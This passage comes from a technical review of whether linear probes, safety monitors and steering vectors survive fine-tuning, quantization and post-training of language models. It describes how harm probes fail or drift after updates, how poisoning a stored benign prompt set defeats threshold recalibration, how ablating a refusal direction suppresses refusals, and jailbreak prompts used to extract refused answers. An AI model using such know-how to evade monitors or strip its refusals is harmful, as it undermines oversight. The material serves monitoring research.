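An AUC converts to d′ as √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC). The distilled Llama-3.1-8B's own probe has an AUC of 0.930, so its d′ is √2 × 1.476, or 2.09. The transferred probe has an AUC of 0.897, so its d′ is √2 × 1.265, or 1.79. The transferred probe therefore keeps 1.79 ÷ 2.09, or about 0.86, of the d′. This is slightly more than the predicted share of 0.82, which is the cosine of the 35.1 degrees by which the safety direction turned. Tsatsos calculates the share for each of the eight tests and averages them to get 0.88, which differs from 0.86 because an average of ratios generally doesn't equal the ratio of the averages.

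Even if the prediction had been exact, the AUC would have fallen only to about 0.886, which is 0.044 below that of the successor's own probe. Much of the apparent conflict between a large rotation and a small loss in AUC comes from measuring them on different scales. A 35-degree rotation reduces the class separation by 18%, and when the classes are well separated, that reduction lowers the AUC only slightly.

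The transferred probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation in the four distilled models, compared with the 82%, 82%, 86% and 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights and so could not affect the score.

Training can change the direction of the mean difference between two classes without changing how far apart a frozen probe scores them on average. Suppose the mean difference is (1.2, 1.6, 0) in the base model and the probe's weights are (0.6, 0.8, 0). The average scores of the two classes are then 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2 apart. If training changes the mean difference to (1.2, 1.6, 1.2), it has turned by 31 degrees, but the average scores are still 2 apart because the probe gives the third coordinate no weight.

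The frozen probe's share of the available separation may still have fallen, because the successor's own probe can use the third coordinate. If the spread is 1 in every coordinate, the own probe's d′ is the length of the new mean difference, 2.33, and the frozen probe's share is 2 ÷ 2.33 = 0.86, which equals cos θ. If prompts vary three times as widely in the third coordinate for unrelated reasons, the own probe gains almost nothing there, so its d′ is 2.04 and the frozen probe's share is 0.98. The frozen probe is therefore more likely to keep a share above cos θ if the rotation goes into directions that are of little use for telling the classes apart.

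*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) defines the "probe-invisible subspace" of any set of probes as all the directions along which none of their scores change. For a single probe on Llama's 4,096 coordinates, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions. Running several different probes shrinks it only slightly, so a model can change a great deal without changing any of the scores.

The evidence that probes do better than the cosine predicts is weak. In three of the four distilled models, the interval for the excess includes zero, and in the instruction-tuned models, the probes kept more than predicted in two cases and less in two. The angle is also a proxy, since Tsatsos measured it between mean differences, and a probe's weights point in a different direction. Tsatsos presents the pattern as exploratory.

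### Fine-tuning that makes a probe fail

Probes fared much worse under the updates tested in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan trained probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and then updated the models with quantization, LoRA or both. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits so that a model needs fewer resources to run. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. A probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of the quantization cases, 43% of the LoRA cases and 54% of the cases that combined LoRA with a quantized model.

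The result depended heavily on the task. Across all the updates, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations, and 8% for the probe that separates XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts. Tsatsos trained on the XSTest prompts, so the choice of dataset may have favored transfer. Duan scored each probe at six fixed layers and found the failures concentrated in particular combinations of task and layer, while Tsatsos used the layer that best separated the training prompts. Neither study isolates the effect of these choices.

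New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still decodable even though the old probe direction no longer worked well. Duan also used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the updated model's activations back to the original's, then applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired the probe in all 111 cases that needed it, by the lenient standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUC.

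### Probes for information that a model refuses to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, used probe transfer to study information that a base model gives but its post-trained version withholds. They worked with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Yi-6B and the chat versions of all three. They asked the models for numbers, such as the average IQ of people from a country or the percentage of people in an occupation with a criminal record. The questions covered 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented names. The chat models refused 63% of the questions on average, ranging from 48% for Yi to 88% for the smaller Gemma.

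The base models answered directly, and their answers became the targets for the probes, whether or not they were true. Many of the questions have no reliable answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman gave each model the neutral prompt "This document describes", followed by the name of the country, person or occupation, and took the activation at the last token. The probe was a linear regression from this activation to the base model's numerical answer.

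They then applied the base model's probe to the chat model's activations for the same sentences. They compared the probe's predictions with the numbers the chat model gave under a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around refusals. One jailbreak showed the model five invented questions with answers, and the other asked it to play an unscrupulous character. They measured the Pearson correlation between predictions and answers, which is 1 when the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

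Probes trained on the chat models themselves were the baseline. For Gemma-2-9B, their correlations were around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Correlations were lower for the other two models, though many were still near 0.6. For the average IQ of a country, correlations exceeded 0.8 across models.

For many questions, the base model's probe did about as well as the chat model's own, most consistently for countries. It did significantly worse in other cases, especially for political leaders and invented names, and the chat model's own probe was often weak there too. Transfer was more reliable for answers produced by the five-example jailbreak. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that instruction tuning suppresses the expression of this information without removing or even relocating it. Their results support that for the questions where transfer worked, and they say it worked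 only sometimes.

This test is also stricter than the one Tsatsos ran, because the correct answers change along with the model. The probe learns to predict the base model's answers, but the researchers grade it against the chat model's, so it can succeed only if the direction has survived and the two models give similar answers. If it fails, the direction may have been lost, or the chat model may just give different numbers. Grading the probe on the chat model's activations against the base model's answers as well would separate these explanations. A success is also ambiguous, because a country's wealth correlates with its infant mortality, its life expectancy and much else, so a probe that had learned to read wealth could predict many of these numbers.

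### Ruling out the wording of the prompts

A probe for harmful requests may respond to words that tend to appear in them, such as "bomb". Such a probe would probably transfer well, because the base model and its successor process the same words. Its success would therefore be weak evidence that a representation of harm had survived.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that harmfulness probes rely heavily on such cues. Their probes exceeded 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from their training datasets, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored above 95% on most of the same datasets. They then made the harmful prompts harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious. When a language model paraphrased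 these harmless prompts to break the pattern, the probes classified 83 to 100% of them correctly.

They also trained probes separately on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The probes for both versions scored about 99% on familiar data. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions from another source, the base models' probes flagged 33 to 47% of the prompts and the instruction-tuned models' probes flagged 34 to 43%. Post-training changed little about how well the probes generalized, as one would expect if they were detecting the same surface patterns at both stages.

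Training and testing a text-only classifier on the same prompts as the probe measures how well the wording alone separates the classes. Tsatsos trained several such classifiers. The best, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, where the base probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. The probes therefore detected something that this classifier could not get from the text, at least on prompts where both classes contain alarming words.

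On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier scored 0.640, and the base probes scored 0.747 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.669 for Llama, 0.702 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.840 for Qwen2.5-32B. Llama's probe beat the text-only classifier by only 0.03, and their intervals overlap. Without this baseline, the 0.042 rise in AUC when Llama's probe was applied to the distilled model would look like excellent transfer.

### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

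A probe used as a filter needs a threshold, and AUC does not measure how well any particular threshold works. Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold of zero, which corresponds to an estimated 50% probability that a prompt is unsafe. On the base models, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of them, although their AUCs on this prompt set changed by at most 0.042. An auditor who relied on AUC would have missed this increase in false positives and reused the filter.

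Thresholds can also fail when the prompts change but the model doesn't. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts but only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, because those generally scored lower. This may explain part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues report on new datasets. AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is the share that the probe flags at one threshold. A probe could have low accuracy there and still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

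Shire and Kim measured threshold drift. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, froze it, and scored the same prompts on the developer's updated version of the model. They made 18 comparisons from 16 public updates. The share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No probe's AUC changed by more than 0.0058.

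A uniform shift in the scores can raise the false positive rate without changing the AUC. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 1.03 above the new average, so about 15% of benign prompts exceed it. In the real updates, both the average and the spread of the scores changed, and Shire and Kim needed both changes to account for the new rates.

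An auditor who has kept a set of benign prompts can correct the false-alarm rate by scoring them on the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This requires no new labels, and it brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts have to be trustworthy, however. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt set with harmful prompts that the probe scored highest, the new threshold fell among the scores of those ten prompts, and the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful requests. Mapping the activations back to the original model, as Duan did, is a poor substitute for resetting the threshold. With one of the two kinds of map that Shire and Kim tried, it preserved the AUC but left the false-alarm rate well away from its target in every case.

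Like AUC, the correlations in the study of refused information don't change if every prediction shifts by the same amount. A transferred probe that put every country's average IQ 30 points too high would have the same Pearson correlation as one that got the numbers right.

### Reading without evidence of use

Tsatsos labels prompts by whether a well-calibrated model should refuse them, and does not record what the models did. A successor that answered every harmful request could produce the same AUCs as one that refused them all, if its activations still separated prompts that should be refused from those that should not. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models which found that a harm probe's preserved AUC did not guarantee that the model still refused.

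Shrivastava and Holtzman compared their probes' predictions with the models' behavior. They asked the jailbroken chat models to compare 15,000 random pairs for each question, such as which of two occupations has the higher average IQ, and worked out an overall ranking from the answers. In Gemma-2-9B, this ranking's rank correlation with the probe's predictions exceeded 0.7 for both the average IQ of an occupation and its percentage of women. They take this as evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. But they trained these probes on the chat model instead of transferring them from the base model, and a correlation would also appear if the comparisons depended on another part of the activations that varies along with the probe's direction. They did not change the activations along that direction to see whether the comparisons changed.

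## Testing whether a steering vector from one stage still controls another

A researcher can test whether a steering vector from one training stage still controls behavior at another by adding it to the second model's activations and measuring how the output changes. A frozen probe tests only whether the direction can still be read.

The researcher extracts a steering vector from the donor, usually a mean difference, and records its length, layer and token position. The researcher then inserts the vector into the recipient at the same layer, because moving it to another layer would change the test, even within one model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the change that each one caused in the layers above. A few layers up, that change was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for those layers.

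Testing at a single strength can make a transferred vector look better or worse than it is. Suppose further training has doubled the scale of the activations, so the recipient's own vector has length 10 and the donor's has length 5. If the two point the same way and the effect is proportional to the length of the added vector, adding each one unscaled gives a transfer ratio of 0.5, even though the direction hasn't changed. Scaling both to the same length gives a ratio of 1. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line and used its slope as the measure of success. The negative strengths help because subtracting a vector that represents a concept should shift the behavior in the opposite direction, which a general disturbance would not do.

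The random control needs to match the transferred vector in length, layer and positions. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude with any particular direction, so nearly all of its effect comes from the general disturbance of adding a vector of that length.

Steering can also produce the intended behavior while damaging the text. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, checked perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, when they chose the layer. They also had GPT-4o answer five yes-or-no questions about the quality of each response. Steering usually lowered quality about as much as writing the instruction into the prompt did, but some steered responses were nonsense or repetition. A test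 that only compares the probabilities of two fixed answers can't detect this damage, so the researcher should also let the model write freely. The researcher can also compare vectors at equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker do.

### Truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B

Du and colleagues tested both probing and steering for truthfulness, and the results agreed. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version and with an SFT model, which other developers had trained from the same base by supervised fine-tuning alone. They used six sets of short statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The truthfulness direction was the mean difference in layer 12 activations between true and false statements. They tested each set with a direction computed from the other five, so no direction was tested on a subject used to compute it.

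For the reading test they used the mean difference as a probe's weights. For the steering test they gave the model four labelled examples and a new statement, then added or subtracted the vector to flip its answer. Let P be the average of the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Their measure is

intervention effect = (P after − P before) ÷ (target − P before),

where the target is 1 for false statements and −1 for true ones. If a model gives false statements an average P of −0.8 and steering raises it to 0.7, the effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.8 = 0.83. An effect of 1 means that steering made the model certain of the opposite answer, and 0 means no change.

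The table shows the results for the Instruct model, with its own probe and vector beside those from the base model.

| Statements about | Own probe, accuracy | Base probe, accuracy | Own vector, effect | Base vector, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
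| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base probe's accuracy was always within four points of that of the Instruct model's own probe. The steering effects differed by −0.03 to +0.04, which gives transfer ratios of 0.96 to 1.06. In the SFT model, the base vector's effect was 0.01 or 0.02 larger than that of the model's own vector on every set. Results for Mistral-7B and its Instruct version were similar, with steering differences of at most 0.02.

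Du and colleagues do not report a random-vector control for this experiment. Adding the base vector made the Instruct model answer "TRUE" to "The city of Paris is in China" with probability 0.94, and subtracting it made the model answer "FALSE" to the statement about France with probability 1.00. Disturbing the model at random would be unlikely to produce such confident wrong answers in both directions.

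The base vector's small lead is harder to interpret. They added each vector at its original length and at a single strength, so the base vector may have led only because it was longer. They also tested only forward transfer, although they suggest that truthfulness probes could be transferred from a post-trained model to its base too. Because the model had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", the experiment does not show whether the vector would change how truthful the model is when it writes freely.

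### Transferring whole activations

Besides steering vectors, which are single directions, Du and colleagues transferred entire activations between models to find out where the models store factual knowledge and whether they store it in the same form. They began with pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the true statement and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the false one, replaced the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and position gave a map of where the model stores the relevant information.

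In both base and post-trained models, the replacements that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last token. For the Llama models, the maps of the base and Instruct versions had correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Every value in the lower half of the range was set to zero before the maps were compared, so the correlations mostly describe where the large effects are and could hide differences among small ones.

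They then inserted the saved activation from one model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse transfer often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves the base model's knowledge representations usable and adds new ones. They present these results as heat maps without success rates, so it is hard to tell how often the reverse transfer failed.

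A failed replacement is also harder to interpret than a failed steering vector. A whole activation contains everything the model has stored at that position, including the format of the prompt and what to write next. If the base model can't use an activation from the post-trained model, any of that content could be the reason, and the base model might still be able to use the fact itself. The recipient model also has to be able to do the task. The Mistral SFT model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false negated statements about Spanish words. Its map for that set had a correlation of −0.08 with the base model's, which reflects its poor answers rather than where it stores knowledge.

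### Instruction vectors in base models

Backward transfer can succeed with instruction-following vectors. Stolfo and colleagues extracted these vectors from pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained a plain request ("List some facts about Lionel Messi"), and the other added a constraint, such as answering in JSON. They averaged the differences between the two prompts' last-token activations across pairs and scaled the result to a unit vector u.

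They chose the strength separately for each activation h, using the rule

c = z̄ − h·u,

where z̄ is the average component along u when the prompt does contain the instruction. If z̄ is 12, an activation with a component of 5 receives a push of 7, and one that already has 11 receives a push of 1. The steered activation therefore has a component along u that is normal for a model that has read the instruction.

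Their test prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether a response follows the instructions. When the prompt left out the format instruction, the four instruction-tuned models followed it in about 10% of responses without steering and about 30% when steered with their own vectors. They then added vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B to the corresponding base models. Both base models followed the instructions more often, whether or not the prompt included them. In the 2B model, the transferred vectors worked better than the base model's own in both conditions. A conciseness vector also transferred in the 9B model, and adding it at greater strength gave shorter responses.

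Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into Spanish. They recorded the average output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, on prompts with a helpful instruction. They then replaced the instruction with irrelevant text and substituted in those averages one head at a time to find which heads most raised the probability of the right answer. They summed the average outputs of the top 20 heads to get the task's instruction function vector, and added it to the residual stream a third of the way up the model, with no instruction in the prompt.

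In the best post-trained models, these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Three of the base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B) improved substantially with the vectors from their post-trained versions and nearly matched those versions' accuracy. The Llama-3.2 base models, smaller models that Meta distilled from larger ones, improved little or got slightly worse.

Some of the benefit may come from a weak baseline. The Llama-3.1-8B base model's own instruction vector was ineffective at the fixed depth used, one third of the way through the network, which Davidson and colleagues consider a poor layer for that model. They repeated the comparison at each model's best layer and report that accuracy rose but the overall pattern stayed the same.

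They also extracted vectors from four checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and added each vector to the model it came from. Vectors extracted from written instructions became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, but their effectiveness changed little after the final reinforcement learning stage. Vectors extracted from worked examples were effective at every stage, including in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to have mattered more for identifying the task from a written instruction than for carrying it out.

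A post-trained model's vector can outperform the base model's own, perhaps because the base model can already produce a response in the right format but represents the instruction weakly when it reads one. The post-trained model may instead only give a less noisy estimate of a direction that both models share. If a base model often ignores an instruction, many of the pairs averaged to make its vector add mostly noise. Davidson and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only prompts on which the model gave the right answer, and three base models still gained from transfer, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

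### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

The vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* were trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, while the model's own weights stayed frozen. As an earlier section noted, transferring Instruct vectors back to base models gave ratios of only 0.28 to 0.38. Forward transfer, from base to Instruct models, gave higher ratios in all three families.

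The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Transferred" means that the Instruct model received the base model's vectors, or the base model received the Instruct model's.

| Family | Recipient | No vectors | Own vectors | Transferred | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instruct | 13.4% | 23.8% | 23.2% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base | 0.5% | 22.7% | 9.0% | 0.38 |
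| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct | 35.8% | 38.9% | 37.5% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 12.0% | 36.4% | 20.8% | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 3.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.9% | 9.2% | 3.2% | 0.28 |

The original table of ratios lists recipients in rows and donors in columns, and reading it the other way round would reverse the finding. The accuracies confirm this layout, since for the smallest base model with Instruct vectors, (9.0 − 0.5) ÷ (22.7 − 0.5) = 0.38, which is the entry in the base row and the Instruct column.

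The ratios for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are the least informative because its own vectors added only about three percentage points, which makes the denominator small. Vectors from the mathematics-specialized model have a ratio of −0.34 in this recipient, even though they caused a loss of only one point.

The Llama figures depend on the prompt format. The ratio of 0.74 came from giving the Instruct model the same plain-text conversation template as the base model. With a template that used the Instruct model's special markers, the Instruct model scored 11.8% without vectors, 26.1% with its own and 11.7% with the base model's, so the ratio fell to about zero. Post-training had not destroyed the model's ability to respond to the base model's vectors, since they worked under the plain-text template. Backward transfer also failed. Instruct vectors trained under the special markers left the base model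 at 0.95%, compared with 0.91% without vectors.

Part of these vectors' effect may have little to do with reasoning. When the researchers trained a vector at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mostly raised the probability that the response would begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the word was "Step" and the effect was weaker. A useful opening word could help several related models even if they share no mechanism for mathematics. But this can explain only part of the transfer, because the transferred sets include a vector at every layer.

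The method of choosing tokens also affects the score. The researchers sampled each token according to the model's probabilities, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3% without vectors and 42.9% with them. When it always took the most probable token, it scored 24.8% without vectors. Less random choices alone could therefore produce more than a third of the gain. A transferred vector that only makes the recipient's choices less random would earn a respectable ratio in this test, so the comparison should include the recipient's score under both procedures.

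### Vectors that are unreliable in their own model

A steering vector can fail after transfer because it was already unreliable before. Tan and colleagues steered two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, on 40 datasets of two-answer questions, most of which tested a trait or opinion the model might express. For each question, they measured how fast the gap between the two answers' scores, before conversion to probabilities, changed as they increased the steering strength. In every dataset the effect varied widely between questions and was sometimes negative. In several, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half the questions.

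An average effect can hide differences between questions. If the recipient's own vector moves 55% of questions by +2 and 45% by −1, its average effect is +0.65, which looks like a modest success. The transfer ratio would be 1 even if a transferred vector produced the same average by moving a different set of questions. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two vectors question by question. If both help and harm the same questions, that is better evidence of shared control than matching averages.

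Some of the variation came from features unrelated to the trait. The models were easier to steer towards option A in some datasets and option B in others, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they extracted the vectors. If post-training changes such a bias, the transfer ratio could change even if the representation of the trait stays the same.

Tan and colleagues also measured how well a vector survives a change of prompt. Much like the transfer ratio, their measure divides the slope for a vector extracted under one prompt by the slope for a vector extracted under the new one. Vectors that steered well under the original prompt usually did so under the new one, though less strongly on average. The vectors generalized better when the model's unsteered behavior was similar under both prompts. Tan and colleagues did not compare checkpoints, but a base model and its post-trained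 version often behave very differently, so a vector might steer less well after transfer even if the direction had survived.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets from the same source to look for properties of the extraction data that predict these failures. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, which is plausible because their mean represents them poorly when they point in different directions. It was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

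Researchers can compute both quantities in the donor and the recipient before steering either model. If the pairs already disagree in the donor, a failed transfer is weak evidence that later training changed anything. If they agree in the donor but disagree in the recipient, the representation has probably changed. Braun also compared seven ways of writing the extraction prompts. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, so a low cosine similarity between a base model's vector and a post-trained model's may come partly from how the prompts were written.

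### Vectors that act through an unused pathway

A successful transfer can also be misleading. Makelov and colleagues warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that intervening along a direction can change a model's output through a pathway the model does not normally use. This problem is especially serious for transferred vectors, because the recipient may have stopped using the pathway that the donor used.

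A probe and a steering vector from a base model can both work on the post-trained model even if that model does not use the activations they target to answer ordinary questions. Suppose two of the base model's activations are (1, 1) for true statements and (−1, −1) for false ones, so the steering vector, which is the difference between the means, is (2, 2). After post-training, the activations are (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. The first number has no effect on the later layers. A positive second number would still push the answer towards "TRUE", but that number is now always zero on ordinary questions, and the model computes its answer from other activations. A frozen probe with weights (1, 1) still separates the statements perfectly, scoring true ones 1 and false ones −1. Adding the steering vector to a false statement's activations gives (1, 2), and the 2 pushes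 the answer towards "TRUE".

Adding an ablation test, the usual remedy, doesn't always show whether the model uses the transferred vector's direction. Removing an unused direction should change nothing, and this holds if the vector is (0, 2), because the activations have no component along it. But if the vector is (2, 2), ablating its direction changes a true statement's activation from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the −0.5 pushes the answer towards "FALSE". The model then seems to depend on the direction, although the ablation has only disturbed the abandoned pathway again.

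Keeping the change to a natural size, as Stolfo and colleagues do, has the same weakness. For a false statement, their rule raises the component along (2, 2) to its average for true statements, which gives (0, 1). The size of the component is normal, but no ordinary statement produces a second number of 1. The rule does prevent a very large push from triggering a response that no ordinary input would. But it has no obvious equivalent for vectors trained by reinforcement learning, because no set of prompts defines their normal value.

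The own-direction baseline exposes the problem in this example. The post-trained model's own mean difference is (2, 0), and adding it has no effect because the later layers ignore the first number. A real model's own vector would rarely have no effect at all, so the warning sign is a transferred vector that clearly outperforms it. The instruction vectors that outperformed the base model's own in Gemma 2 2B show this sign, but that result also fits the more favorable explanations. Researchers can investigate further by splitting the transferred vector into the part along the recipient's own vector and the remainder, then steering with each. Here the first part is (2, 0), which has no effect, so the steering effect comes entirely from the remainder, (0, 2).

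For truthfulness, the base model's vector and the post-trained model's own vector had almost equal effects, so the base vector is unlikely to work through a pathway that only the base model used. However, Du and colleagues did not ablate the truthfulness direction, and they steered at five consecutive layers (8 to 12), so the additions can accumulate in the residual stream to more than the natural difference between true and false statements. Their results are good evidence that the base model's direction can still control these answers, but weaker evidence that the post-trained model relies on it without steering. Ablation would help to test this, but a null result would be inconclusive because the model might hold the same information along a second direction.

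## Refusal directions: why the answer depends on which way the vector is carried

For truthfulness, the base model's vector steered post-trained models about as well as their own vectors did. A refusal vector taken from a post-trained model usually works in its base model, but one taken from the base model often has little effect in the post-trained model.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that later studies adapted. They computed the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at many layers and token positions, then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, ablating a single direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusal of harmless ones. Most of the studies below measure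 refusal as the share of responses that begin with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This measure misses refusals that are worded differently, which are more common in base models.

### From the chat model back to the base model

Arditi and colleagues also ran four base models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the corresponding chat model's refusal direction. The similarity was higher for harmful instructions than for harmless ones, so they inferred that post-training repurposes a direction the base model already has.

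This amounts to a backward transfer test of a probe, because the chat model's direction could separate the two kinds of request in the base model. But the paper did not add the direction to the base models or ablate it there, so the result does not show whether the direction controlled anything before post-training.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, tested refusal steering on three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Without steering, the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Base and chat models both refused about 3% of harmless requests. The researchers used 32 pairs of instructions to extract one refusal direction from each base model and one from its chat version, then applied both to the base model.

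Adding a refusal direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%. It also made them refuse harmless requests. They almost never refused these without the added direction, so this is the more informative test. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the chat model's direction removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training in these two families strengthened a refusal mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

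The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. Adding either direction still caused refusals, but the base model's own direction often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't do the task. Ablation did not work on the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, the chat version, ablating its own direction reduced refusal but ablating the base model's direction did not, so forward transfer failed.

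LLaMA 1 was also the only one of the three models pretrained on web text collected before ChatGPT's release. The newer base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts during pretraining, which would make them poor examples of a model before any assistant training. Commenters on the post added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen2's pretraining data included synthetic text and instruction data, which suggests that Qwen 1.5's might have too. LLaMA 1 also writes worse responses in general, so Kissane and colleagues do not treat the difference in data as the established cause.

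Base models' refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. A commenter on the post reports that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain format. It refused all of them when the prompt began with Vicuna's description of a helpful assistant, though many of those refusals were incompetent.

### From the base model forward

Du and colleagues tested transfer the opposite way. They extracted refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then tested them on 100 of each by adding the directions on the harmless requests and ablating them on the harmful ones.

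The table lists refusal rates with no intervention, with the recipient's own direction, and with the transferred direction, in that order. For ablation, the transfer ratio is the drop in refusal rate from ablating the transferred direction divided by the drop from ablating the recipient's own.

| Recipient | Donor | Addition, harmless requests | Ratio | Ablation, harmful requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
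| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | Base | 1%, 100%, 85% | 0.85 | 99%, 79%, 99% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Base | 0%, 100%, 8% | 0.08 | 98%, 1%, 95% | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | SFT | 0%, 100%, 98% | 0.98 | 98%, 1%, 36% | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | Base | 2%, 75%, 9% | 0.10 | 98%, 0%, 87% | 0.11 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B Chat | Base | 3%, 68%, 27% | 0.37 | 85%, 4%, 13% | 0.89 |

Du and colleagues summarize these results as limited forward transfer. That describes Llama Instruct and Gemma well, but other ratios in the table reach 0.85 and 0.89. Du and colleagues count Qwen among the failures, although ablating the base model's direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%. In Qwen, the base model's direction was therefore nearly sufficient for the ablation test, but adding it caused only about a third as many new refusals as adding the chat model's own direction.

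The ratio of 0 for the SFT model is weak evidence that the base direction failed. Ablating the SFT model's own direction lowered its refusal rate only from 99% to 79%, so there was little effect for the base direction to reproduce. The SFT direction itself was sound, because ablating it in the Instruct model lowered refusal by 62 points, three times as much as in the SFT model. The SFT model probably has other ways of refusing that remain when this direction is ablated.

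Ablating the base direction also had a small effect in the base model itself, lowering refusal from 21% to 17%. Adding it raised refusal of harmless requests there from 1% to 59%, compared with refusal rates of 85% when it was added to the SFT model and 8% in the Instruct model. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning left the SFT model especially prone to refuse and that the DPO stage of the Instruct model's training reduced this tendency. But the Instruct model was not trained from the SFT model, so any other difference in their training could be responsible.

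### Combining the two sets of results

Du and colleagues state in their introduction that the refusal direction transfers backward but not forward. They tested only forward transfer, into post-trained models, and cite Kissane and colleagues for the backward result. The asymmetry therefore comes from comparing two studies, which have two model families in common.

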